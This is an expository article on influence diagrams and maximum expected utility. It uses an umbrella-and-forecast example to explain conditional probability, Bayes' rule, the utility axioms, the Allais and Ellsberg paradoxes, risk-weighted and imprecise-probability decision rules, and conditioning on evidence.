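# Maximum expected utility in influence diagrams: how an agent chooses, what it assumes about evidence, and how it can check its predictions

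## The parts of an influence diagram

An influence diagram, also called a decision network, is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what a decision maker is unsure about, what it can choose, and how much it values the possible results. Arrows show how the nodes are related. Decision analysts, who advise governments and companies on difficult choices, developed influence diagrams in the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers later used them to model how an *agent* (a person, a robot or a program) might choose under uncertainty. Under the usual rule, maximum expected utility, the agent takes the action whose utility, given what it has observed, is highest on average over the possible outcomes.

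*12.3 Sequential Decisions*, a chapter on the website of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook (artint.info), gives a small example. An agent must decide whether to take an umbrella when it goes out. It cares about the weather and whether it has the umbrella. It cannot see the coming weather, but it sees a forecast that is fairly reliable and sometimes wrong.

### Nodes and arrows

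A *chance node* is a quantity the agent does not set directly. The example has two chance nodes, Weather (dry or wet) and Forecast (sunny, cloudy or rainy). A *decision node* is a choice with a list of options. The example has one, Umbrella, with the options to take it or leave it. A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow into it, and a *utility node* is a function that gives each combination of its parents' values a number for how good it is. Chance nodes usually appear as ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and the utility node as a diamond, though some authors use a different shape for the utility node.

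Four arrows connect these nodes, and an arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters. The arrow from Weather to Forecast enters a chance node, so it represents probabilistic dependence. A rainy forecast is more likely on a wet day than on a dry one. The arrow from Forecast to Umbrella enters a decision node. Such an arrow is called an *information arc*, and here it means that the agent knows the forecast when choosing. The other two arrows run from Weather and Umbrella into the utility node because the utility function takes both as inputs.

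An information arc shows only what the agent will have seen by the time it makes the decision. Ross Shachter, a decision analyst, notes in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that people like to ask what a decision "depends upon", and that the arrows into the decision node do not show this. A good choice about the umbrella depends on everything in the diagram, including how unpleasant it is to get wet.

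The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. No arrow runs from Weather to Umbrella, so the agent has to choose before it sees the weather. No arrow runs from Umbrella to Weather, because carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. No arrow runs from Forecast to the utility node, because the agent does not care about the forecast for its own sake. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, explain that an arrow between two chance nodes means that one *may* depend on the other. A modeller can therefore always add such an arrow without asserting anything false, provided it does not create a loop, whereas leaving it out makes a stronger claim. Adding an information arc (an arrow into a decision node), however, usually gives the agent more information to act on and so changes the problem.

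Howard and Matheson also distinguish the two kinds of arrow by how freely the modeller can choose their direction. Information arcs follow the order of events, since the agent must see the forecast before it can use it. An arrow between chance nodes reflects a somewhat arbitrary choice of which variable's probability to state conditional on the other, and the modeller can often reverse it by calculation. The arrow need not run from cause to effect, although Shachter observes that people generally find a model easier to build that way.

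The arrows in an influence diagram cannot lead from a node back to itself, because there would then be no order in which to work out the probabilities. A node's *descendants* are all the nodes that its arrows lead to, directly or through other nodes. Umbrella is a descendant of Weather through Forecast, but this does not mean that the agent knows the weather when it decides.

### The tables

The graph shows which quantities depend on which, and tables give the numbers. Each chance node has a table that lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. The probabilities for any one combination must sum to 1 (Poole and Mackworth, *9.3 Belief Networks*, artint.info). Weather has no parents, so its table has a single row: wet with probability 0.3 and dry with 0.7. Forecast has one parent with two values, so its table has two rows.

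| Weather | Forecast sunny | Forecast cloudy | Forecast rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| wet | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The entries are *conditional probabilities*. The 0.6 in the bottom row, written P(rainy | wet), is the probability of a rainy forecast given that the day is wet. The utility node also has a table, but its entries measure value, so they don't have to sum to any particular total.

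| Weather | Umbrella taken | Umbrella left |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 20 | 100 |
| wet | 70 | 0 |

The best result is a dry day without the umbrella, and the worst is a wet day without it. On these numbers, carrying it on a dry day is quite a serious nuisance.

**The Umbrella node has no probability table.** It contains only its two options. The model doesn't include a number for P(take), or for the probability that the agent takes the umbrella given a rainy forecast, because the agent settles the matter by choosing. Shachter makes the same point about influence diagrams in general, where the modeller supplies probabilities for the chance nodes and solving the problem determines what happens at the decision nodes.

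Whether something is a decision or a chance event therefore depends on whose diagram it is. Shachter's example is a screening test for a disease. The patient chooses the treatment that follows the test, so the treatment is a decision node in the patient's diagram. A health care provider deciding whether to offer the test does not control that choice, so in the provider's diagram the treatment is a chance node with probabilities attached. Likewise, a neighbour who had watched the agent leave the house every morning for a year might well put a probability on the agent taking the umbrella, but that probability would belong in the neighbour's diagram.

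### From tables to a joint distribution

A *joint distribution* gives a probability to every complete combination of values. For the two chance nodes, the probability of each combination is the probability of the weather multiplied by the probability of the forecast given that weather.

| Weather | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dry | sunny | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| dry | cloudy | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
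| dry | rainy | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| wet | sunny | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| wet | cloudy | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| wet | rainy | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |

The six numbers sum to 1. The same method works for a graph of any size. The laws of probability always allow one to write a joint probability as a chain of factors, the first quantity's probability, then the second's given the first, then the third's given the first two, and so on. The missing arrows shorten the chain, because each quantity needs conditioning only on its parents:

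P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This formula covers chance nodes. Adding the umbrella decision gives twelve combinations, and the tables alone do not assign probabilities to them because nothing in the model gives the chance of taking or leaving the umbrella. Those probabilities are defined once someone specifies a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Any policy will do, even an odd one. Poole and Mackworth use the policy of taking the umbrella when the forecast is cloudy and leaving it at home otherwise. Under that policy, each of the six rows above goes with exactly one action. For example, a wet day with a rainy forecast and the umbrella left at home has probability 0.18, and the same day with the umbrella taken has probability zero. The policy adds no factor to the product and only determines which combinations can occur.

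The probabilities of a chance node can depend on the agent's decisions, though those of the weather and the forecast in the umbrella problem do not. In another of Poole and Mackworth's problems, an agent that has received a report of people leaving a building can check for smoke before it decides whether to call the fire department. It sees smoke only if there is smoke and it looks. Seeing smoke is a chance node with a decision among its parents, so its probability is undetermined until we specify whether the agent looks. This is why Howard and Matheson prescribe specifying a probability table for every chance node and a rule for every decision node before deriving a joint distribution over all these nodes.

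### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The forecast is useful because it changes how likely rain is. *Evidence* means the observed values of chance nodes, and *conditioning* means revising probabilities to account for that evidence. Poole and Mackworth, in artint.info's *8.1 Probability*, describe conditioning as ruling out every combination of values that conflicts with the evidence, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

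Suppose the forecast is rainy. Four of the six rows drop out. The remaining two have probabilities 0.07 (dry) and 0.18 (wet), which sum to 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.28 for a dry day and 0.72 for a wet one. The probability of rain was 0.3 before the forecast (the *prior*) and is 0.72 after it (the *posterior*). In symbols, for a hypothesis h and evidence e with a probability above zero,

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

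Bayes' rule follows in one line. The probability of h and e together equals P(h | e) × P(e), and it also equals P(e | h) × P(h). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(e) gives

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

For the rainy forecast, this is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.25 = 0.72, as before. The denominator is the sum of 0.6 × 0.3 for wet days and 0.1 × 0.7 for dry days. The same steps give a probability of rain of about 0.35 after a cloudy forecast and about 0.08 after a sunny one.

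The rule is useful because one direction is usually much easier to estimate than the other. In Poole and Mackworth's medical example, how a disease produces symptoms is fairly stable from place to place, but the probability of the disease given the symptoms depends on how common the disease is among the people being considered. Similarly, if the agent moved somewhere with rain on only 5 percent of days and equally reliable forecasters, the Forecast table could stay the same, but a rainy forecast would now mean a 24 percent chance of rain.

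Conditioning on a fact is different from writing the fact into the model. An agent that hears a rainy forecast keeps its Forecast table and conditions on the value "rainy". If it overwrote the table so that the forecast was rainy with probability 1 on both dry and wet days, the forecast would carry no information about the weather, and the probability of rain would stay at 0.3.

### The same problem as a decision tree

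The older way to draw a decision problem is a *decision tree*, which branches at each event in the order the agent meets it. The umbrella tree starts with three branches, one for each forecast. Each of these splits into taking or leaving the umbrella, and each of those splits into dry or wet weather. This makes twelve paths, each ending in a utility, and the weather appears in six places.

Much of the difference is in which probabilities the analyst has to supply. The first branches of the tree need the overall probability of each forecast (0.535 for sunny, 0.215 for cloudy and 0.25 for rainy), and the last branches need the probability of rain given each forecast. None of these numbers is in the original tables, and they aren't the natural ones to ask a weather expert for. Howard and Matheson thought the main trouble with trees was that the order in which the agent learns things is rarely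 the order in which people can best judge probabilities. Analysts worked around this by drawing a second tree for the judgements and then "flipping" it with Bayes' rule.

In an influence diagram the flip is a single operation called *arc reversal*. It replaces the arrow from Weather to Forecast with one from Forecast to Weather and changes the tables to the numbers just given. The joint distribution stays the same. In a larger graph, each of the two nodes also gains the other's parents, and the reversal is allowed only when no other path of arrows leads from the first node to the second. The analyst can therefore build the diagram in the order that suits the experts and leave the conversion to a computer.

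Trees and diagrams also differ in size. Each yes-or-no quantity added to every path of a tree doubles the number of paths, so ten of them produce 1,024 paths. In a diagram, each one adds a node and a table whose size depends only on that node's parents. A tree does make it easier to follow a single scenario from start to finish. Some influence diagrams have no equivalent tree, such as one with two decision makers who observe different things.

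### Where influence diagrams came from

According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a note in *Decision Analysis*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. They wanted to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected, but there were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. At first they wanted the diagrams only as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability judgements. They then found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers.

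Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice described the method in a 1976 report, and Howard and Matheson wrote their own account of it in 1981. The 1981 paper was influential and circulated as a technical report and in the 1984 collection, but no journal published it until *Decision Analysis* reprinted it as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that readers had trouble finding a copy before then.

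Two researchers disagree about how much influence diagrams mattered to artificial intelligence. Judea Pearl did much to develop Bayesian networks, which are in effect influence diagrams with only chance nodes. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, judges that the original work had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because it lacked the formal underpinnings that Bayesian networks later had. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, calls the impact substantial. The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, since Pearl is discussing reasoning from evidence, where Bayesian networks became the main tool, and Boutilier is mostly discussing decision making, for which a graph also needs choices and utilities.

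## Averaging utility and choosing the best action

Once the tables exist, choosing an action takes only multiplication and addition. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's *expected utility*, and under maximum expected utility (MEU) the agent takes the action with the largest total. In symbols, for an action a and evidence e,

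EU(a | e) = Σₓ P(x | a, e) × U(a, x)

Here x ranges over the possible values of the uncertain quantities the agent cares about, and U(a, x) is the entry for a and x in the utility table. P(x | a, e) conditions on a because an action can change what is likely to happen. People disagree about whether to treat a as evidence or as a cause, but the distinction doesn't matter in the umbrella example because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

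The procedure has four steps:

1. Enter the evidence, by conditioning the chance nodes on whatever the agent has observed.
2. For each action, compute the probability of each outcome.
3. Multiply each probability by the matching utility and add up the products.
4. Take the action with the largest total. If two actions tie for the largest, either will do.

Suppose the agent has not heard a forecast. It has no evidence to enter, so the probability of rain stays at 0.3.

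- Leave the umbrella: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- Take the umbrella: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35

The agent leaves it at home. The Forecast node doesn't affect this calculation. Poole and Mackworth's *One-Off Decisions* gives an algorithm for problems without observations. The algorithm first deletes every node that has no path of arrows to the utility node, including an unseen forecast. It then averages over the remaining chance nodes, which leaves one number for each combination of choices.

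In their own example, the choice does change the probabilities. A delivery robot can take a short way, with a 0.2 chance of an accident on the stairs, or a much slower long way, with a 0.01 chance. It can also wear pads, which add weight but make an accident less severe.

| Pads | Way | Utility if accident | Utility if none | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | short | 35 | 95 | 83 |
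| yes | long | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |
| no | short | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| no | long | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |

The robot should wear pads and go the short way. Pads are worth wearing on the short way but not on the long one, so the robot has to choose the pads and the route together by comparing all four combinations.

### How likely rain has to be

The umbrella decision depends on a single probability, so we can work out exactly where it flips. Let p be the probability of rain. Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 100(1 − p), and taking it has 20(1 − p) + 70p, which simplifies to 20 + 50p. Taking it is better when

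20 + 50p > 100 − 100p, which means p > 80/150 = 8/15 ≈ 0.533

Taking the umbrella lowers utility by 80 on a dry day (100 − 20) and raises it by 70 on a wet day (70 − 0). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 80/(80 + 70). Only these differences matter, so adding 1,000 to both entries for wet days would leave the choice unchanged. A rainy forecast raises the probability of rain to 0.72, which is enough to change the decision.

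The action with the highest expected utility can differ from the action that is best in the most likely case. At p = 0.52, leaving the umbrella has expected utility 48 and taking it has 46, so the agent leaves it. But rain is more likely than not, and the agent is better off with the umbrella when it rains, so an agent that considered only the most likely weather would take it.

A loss of two points is small, but the shortcut can lose far more. Suppose that getting soaked would put the agent in hospital, with a utility of −1,000 instead of 0. At a 0.3 chance of rain, dry weather is still the most likely, so an agent using the shortcut leaves the umbrella at home. Leaving it now has an expected utility of −230, against 35 for taking it. The shortcut also fails for the robot. An accident is unlikely on either route, so a robot that ignored accidents would go the short way without pads and get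 an expected utility of 80.6 instead of 83. To choose well, an agent also needs the probabilities and utilities of the less likely outcomes.

### Why an agent should average

One defence of averaging is that an agent facing the same choice thousands of times, independently, would almost certainly collect more total utility by picking the action with the higher average. But many important choices come only once. The argument also assumes that utilities are worth adding up, which is part of what needs explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), long-run arguments fell somewhat out of favour as fewer theorists took utility to measure something real, such as strength of desire.

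In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead from an agent's preferences among *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their conditions, or axioms, as follows.

- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
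- *Transitivity:* if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- *Independence:* if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third outcome C.

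The umbrella example shows how these axioms lead to averaging. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome and some lottery over the best outcome (dry, umbrella left) and the worst (wet, umbrella left). If the agent is indifferent between a wet day with the umbrella and a 70 percent chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, we give that day a utility of 70. Likewise, the utility of 20 for a dry day with the umbrella means that the agent is indifferent between that day and a 20 percent chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. Few people dislike carrying an umbrella that much, but the axioms allow such a preference.

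Independence lets the agent replace each outcome with its matching lottery. Taking the umbrella then gives a 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the best outcome, and leaving it gives a 0.70 chance. This step also assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not about how many stages the lottery has. Both actions are now lotteries over the same two outcomes, so the agent prefers the one with the better chance of the best outcome. These chances are the earlier expected utilities divided by 100. On this account, averaging follows from the laws of probability once utility measures which lotteries the agent finds equally good, so it requires no extra assumption about how to treat risk.

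Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not require the agent to do any arithmetic. An agent could satisfy the axioms by habit or instinct, and we could still describe it as maximising expected utility.

The axioms fix the utility scale only up to *positive linear rescaling*, so we can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly describe the same temperatures with different zeros and units. Doubling the umbrella utilities and subtracting 50 gives expected utilities of 90 for leaving the umbrella and 20 for taking it, and the threshold stays at 8/15. Changes that preserve only the order of the outcomes can change which action is best.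 Raising the two outcomes for taking the umbrella from 20 and 70 to 90 and 95 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but taking it now averages 91.5, while leaving it still averages 70. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, we also can't use these numbers to compare utilities between people.

The strength of this argument depends on the axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the *money pump*. An agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C, would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A. It would end up with A again, but less money. Completeness is harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that an agent should accept a small enough risk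 of death for an extra $10. Many people say they would refuse, but most would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 note. Independence has attracted the most criticism, because many people violate it on purpose.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in their lotteries as given, but weather probabilities have to be estimated. Even if the 0.3 in the Weather table comes partly from records, someone still has to judge whether those records apply to this morning.

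The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent's probabilities, too, can be derived from its preferences. His agent chooses among *acts*, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, gives a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads is more likely. We can measure a probability by comparing such a bet with one whose chances are known. If an agent is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it draws one of 30 marked tickets from 100, it gives rain a probability of 0.3.

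Savage's conditions are more elaborate. In outline, they are these:

- **P1** combines completeness and transitivity.
- **P2**, the *sure-thing principle*, has the agent ignore any states in which two acts give the same outcome.
- **P3** requires the ranking of outcomes to stay the same whichever state occurs.
- **P4** requires that the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on.
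- **P5** requires that the agent is not indifferent between everything.
- **P6** requires that one can divide the possible states finely enough for changing an act's outcome in any one part not to reverse a strict preference.

From these, Savage derived a single probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function, again fixed up to positive linear rescaling. The agent prefers the action with the higher expected utility under these two functions.

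These probabilities need not be accurate. Savage's theorem is about whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other, so an agent that puts the chance of rain in a desert at 0.9 can still satisfy every axiom.

The theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including strange ones such as an act that produces a miserable wet walk even when there is no rain. The sure-thing principle is also plausible only if the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. That condition holds for taking an umbrella, which doesn't change the chance of rain, but fails for smoking if the states are how long the smoker lives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems in 1965 by making the probabilities conditional on the act, as in the formula at the start of this section. In his theory, however, preferences no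 longer always determine a single probability function.

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) describes an agent that may not know which causal model is true, so it gives each candidate model a probability. For each action, the agent calculates the probabilities of the outcomes under each model and averages them across the models before applying the utilities. Within a model, the action is an *intervention*, written do(a), which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

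This can change the robot's choice. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.25 to a second model in which pads make it clumsy, raising the chance of an accident on the short way to 0.4. Its overall chance of an accident with pads is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. The expected utility of wearing pads on the short way falls from 83 to 80, below the 80.6 for going without them. The robot therefore goes without pads, even though it thinks the arrow from pads to accidents probably doesn't exist. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues derive their version of Savage's theorem by adding the axiom that choosing amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model. Because the theorem assumes that choices work this way, it offers little to persuade readers who doubt it.

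### Choices that no utilities can explain

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices in which many people, on reflection, break the independence axiom. In one version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and each gamble pays as follows.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
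| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because both gambles will probably pay nothing and D has the larger prize. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of the three amounts, preferring A to B requires 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, after cancelling the 0.89u₁ common to both. Preferring D to C requires 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁, so no utilities can satisfy both preferences. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where the gambles in each pair pay the same amount. Under independence (or Savage's sure-thing principle), that column should not affect the choice.

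Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example challenges the probabilities instead. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the opposite. An influence diagram of the urn needs a probability table for the colour of the drawn ball, and no table fits both preferences. People seem to favour the bets whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

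None of this refutes MEU as advice, since people could be making mistakes. But many of them stand by these choices after seeing the argument against them.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes the Allais choices at face value. In her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, people may differ in how much they value each outcome and, separately, in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in turn. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability p of getting at least that much. Buchak multiplies it by r(p), where the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

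A cautious agent might have r(p) = p² and assign utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to the three amounts in the Allais gambles. It would value A at 1 and B at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so it would prefer A. It would value C at 0.11² = 0.0121 and D at 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so it would prefer D. Both preferences match the common choices. With the same utilities, an agent that maximised expected utility would choose B and D.

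The same function also lowers the chance of rain at which the agent takes the umbrella, from 0.533 to about 0.45. The value of leaving the umbrella becomes 100(1 − p)², and the value of taking it becomes 20 + 50p². The agent assigns the same utility to getting soaked as before but gives that possibility more weight.

Expected utility theorists usually explain caution by the shape of the utility function. If a second million adds less utility than the first, the agent will turn down some fair bets. Buchak and others reply that this explanation treats two different attitudes as one. One person might prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two because a second cup would make them ill, while another would enjoy both cups equally but wants to be sure of one. Matthew Rabin also proved that explaining caution about small bets by the shape of the utility function has absurd consequences.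 Someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main replies from defenders of expected utility, along with the problems they face. One is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing from gamble B after turning down a guaranteed million comes with regret, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing from gamble D. Giving these outcomes separate utilities removes the contradiction. But if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choices could violate the theory, so its defenders need some limit on which differences count.

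The other reply is that agents who break independence can make plans that they later abandon. Suppose the cautious agent above will learn whether its ticket is among the first eleven before it chooses. If it isn't, the agent gets $1 million. If it is, the agent can take $1 million or accept a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, its best plan is to take the sure million, since the two plans are equivalent to gambles A and B. But once it learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 and the sure million is worth 1, so it abandons the plan. An agent maximising expected utility with the same utilities would plan to gamble and then do so. Critics add that risk-weighted agents will sometimes refuse free information. Some defenders of the rival theories deny that these results always follow, while others accept the results but deny that they are irrational.

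The redescription reply seems weak, but the argument from changed plans is harder to dismiss for an agent that has to act repeatedly. An engineer who wants a machine to carry out today's plan tomorrow has a practical reason to prefer MEU, even if people may reasonably depart from it when choosing between lottery tickets.

### When a probability is only a range

One response to Ellsberg's urn is for the agent to replace its single probability function with a set of them, all compatible with its evidence. In the urn, the probability of black would range from 0 to 2/3. Each action then has a range of expected utilities, and the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges.

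Suppose the umbrella agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.40 and 0.65. Suppose it also has a third option, a hooded coat with a utility of 46 in any weather.

| Action | Expected utility if P(rain) = 0.40 | Expected utility if P(rain) = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| leave the umbrella | 60 | 35 |
| take the umbrella | 40 | 52.5 |
| wear the coat | 46 | 46 |

Under *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin), the agent picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest, which here is the coat. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to a game against an opponent who chooses the least favourable distribution. The rule explains the common choices with the urn, since the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It is also very cautious, because it selects the coat even though the coat is not the best action at any single probability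 of rain. At every probability, at least one of leaving or taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 46.67 or more. The optimistic counterpart, *Γ-maximax*, uses only the highest value in each range, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

Other rules only narrow the options. Under *E-admissibility*, an action is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the set, which allows leaving or taking the umbrella but excludes the coat. *Maximality* excludes an action only if a single alternative beats it at every probability. Neither umbrella option beats the coat at every probability, so maximality permits all three. *Interval dominance* excludes an action only if its highest expected utility is below another action's lowest, so it is at least as permissive as maximality. If the range were 0.2 to 0.4, all of these rules would favour leaving the umbrella, since the whole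 range is below the threshold of 0.533. Imprecision complicates the choice only when the range includes a point at which the best action changes.

Influence diagrams can represent such ranges. In *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* (2013), the modeller gives a lower bound for each entry in a chance node's table. Lower bounds of 0.40 for wet and 0.35 for dry produce the range above, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Solving the diagram gives a set of admissible decisions instead of a single best one, and takes about as much computation as solving an ordinary diagram once.

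de Campos and Ji (2012), in *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities*, use imprecision even for the choices. They replace each decision node with a chance node whose probabilities are unknown, and rescale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 so that they can treat them as probabilities too. A search for the unknown probabilities that maximise the total then finds the best strategy. Ranges at ordinary chance nodes fit into the same calculation, though they make the search larger. One has to be careful about what the search maximises. If it also chooses the most favourable probability of rain, the agent is following the optimistic rule.

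Critics object that sets of probabilities can lead to bad sequences of choices, and some see no good practical reason to avoid unknown chances. Another difficulty is that an agent with two admissible actions still has to choose one. For many problems, it may be enough to use a single probability and check whether the decision would change anywhere in the plausible range.

### Whether causes should constrain utilities

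The axioms place almost no limits on what an agent values. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that an agent's beliefs about causes should often limit the form of its utility function. Taking a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, but only because they think the pill relieves headaches. If they learned that it does nothing, its value to them should no longer depend on whether they have a headache.

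Vassend's *value causal Markov condition* mirrors a standard principle about probability. In a causal graph, once we know a variable's direct causes (its parents), its other non-descendants give no further information about how likely its values are. Vassend defines the value of x given y as u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y), which is how much x adds once y is in place. Under the condition, given a variable's direct effects (its children), what the variable adds does not depend on any other variable that isn't one of its ancestors.

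In Vassend's main example, a doctor considers giving an antibiotic, which can relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Once we fix whether the symptoms improve and whether the reaction occurs, the risk factor should make no difference to the value of giving the drug. It still affects the drug's expected utility because it changes the chance of a reaction.

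The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables, a requirement that Vassend calls *value sufficiency*. In the umbrella problem, a causal graph might contain only Weather and Umbrella, with no arrow between them. Neither variable has any children, so under the condition the umbrella should add the same value in any weather. But in the utility table it adds 70 on a wet day and subtracts 80 on a dry one. The graph must therefore be missing some shared effects, such as whether the agent gets soaked and whether it has carried the umbrella for nothing. Adding these as chance nodes would show the reasons for the four utilities in the table.

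If the condition holds, total utility is a sum of terms, one for each variable given its children, so a modeller has fewer questions to ask. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, but if none has more than two children, the modeller needs at most about 80 judgements. When the causal graph changes, the modeller needs to revise only the terms for variables whose children have changed. Vassend also uses the sum to give a method for drawing influence diagrams. Each variable that has value of its own gets a utility node, with arrows into that node from the variable and its children.

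Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions, including one from causal decision theory, that the value of an intervention should depend only on its effects and on whatever influences them. People who reject that assumption have less reason to accept the condition, although Vassend thinks it can hold on other grounds. A modeller can also defend the condition against any violation by blaming a missing shared effect, much as in the redescription reply to Allais. Unlike that reply, however, this defence makes a claim about the world that can be tested. For example, a trial can settle whether orange juice interacts badly with a medicine.

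## Acting on what has been observed

When the forecast is rainy, the agent conditions on it before averaging. The probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.72, and the expected utilities become:

- Take the umbrella: 0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 70 = 56
- Leave the umbrella: 0.28 × 100 + 0.72 × 0 = 28

After observing a forecast, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given that forecast. It can also choose a policy in advance, which specifies an action for each possible forecast. Three forecasts and two actions allow eight policies, but the agent doesn't have to compare all eight. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one term per forecast. Each term is the probability of the forecast times the expected utility, given that forecast, of the action chosen for it. The agent can therefore choose the best action for each forecast separately.

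| Forecast | Probability | Term if taken | Term if left |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.535 | 12.95 | 49 |
| cloudy | 0.215 | 8.05 | 14 |
| rainy | 0.25 | 14 | 7 |
| total | 1 | 35 | 70 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only on a rainy forecast, which has an expected utility of 49 + 14 + 14 = 77. Taking it on cloudy forecasts as well would lower this to 71.05. Taking it only on cloudy forecasts, the odd policy mentioned earlier, yields 64.05, less than the 70 from always leaving the umbrella at home.

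### What conditioning takes for granted

The figure of 0.72 is right only if the forecast really was rainy, the agent has included everything else it knows about the weather and modelled how the forecast reached it, and its probability tables still describe the forecaster.

Ordinary conditioning treats the observation as certain, which *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) describes as assuming a fully reliable process of observation. If the agent misheard "sunny" as "rainy", the chance of rain is really about 0.08. But the agent has given the sunny forecast a probability of zero, and further conditioning cannot correct the mistake because it never raises a probability from zero.

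The agent also has to use all its relevant evidence, a rule philosophers call the *requirement of total evidence*. Suppose the forecast is cloudy, which puts the chance of rain at 0.35, but the agent has also seen its barometer fall. If a fall is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, whatever the forecast, the chance of rain is 0.62 and the agent should take the umbrella. The agent should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent stations that both forecast rain would raise the probability to 0.94, but if one station merely repeats the other, it stays at 0.72, the probability after a single forecast of rain. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between this requirement and rules against discrimination, which restrict the use of facts such as an applicant's sex.

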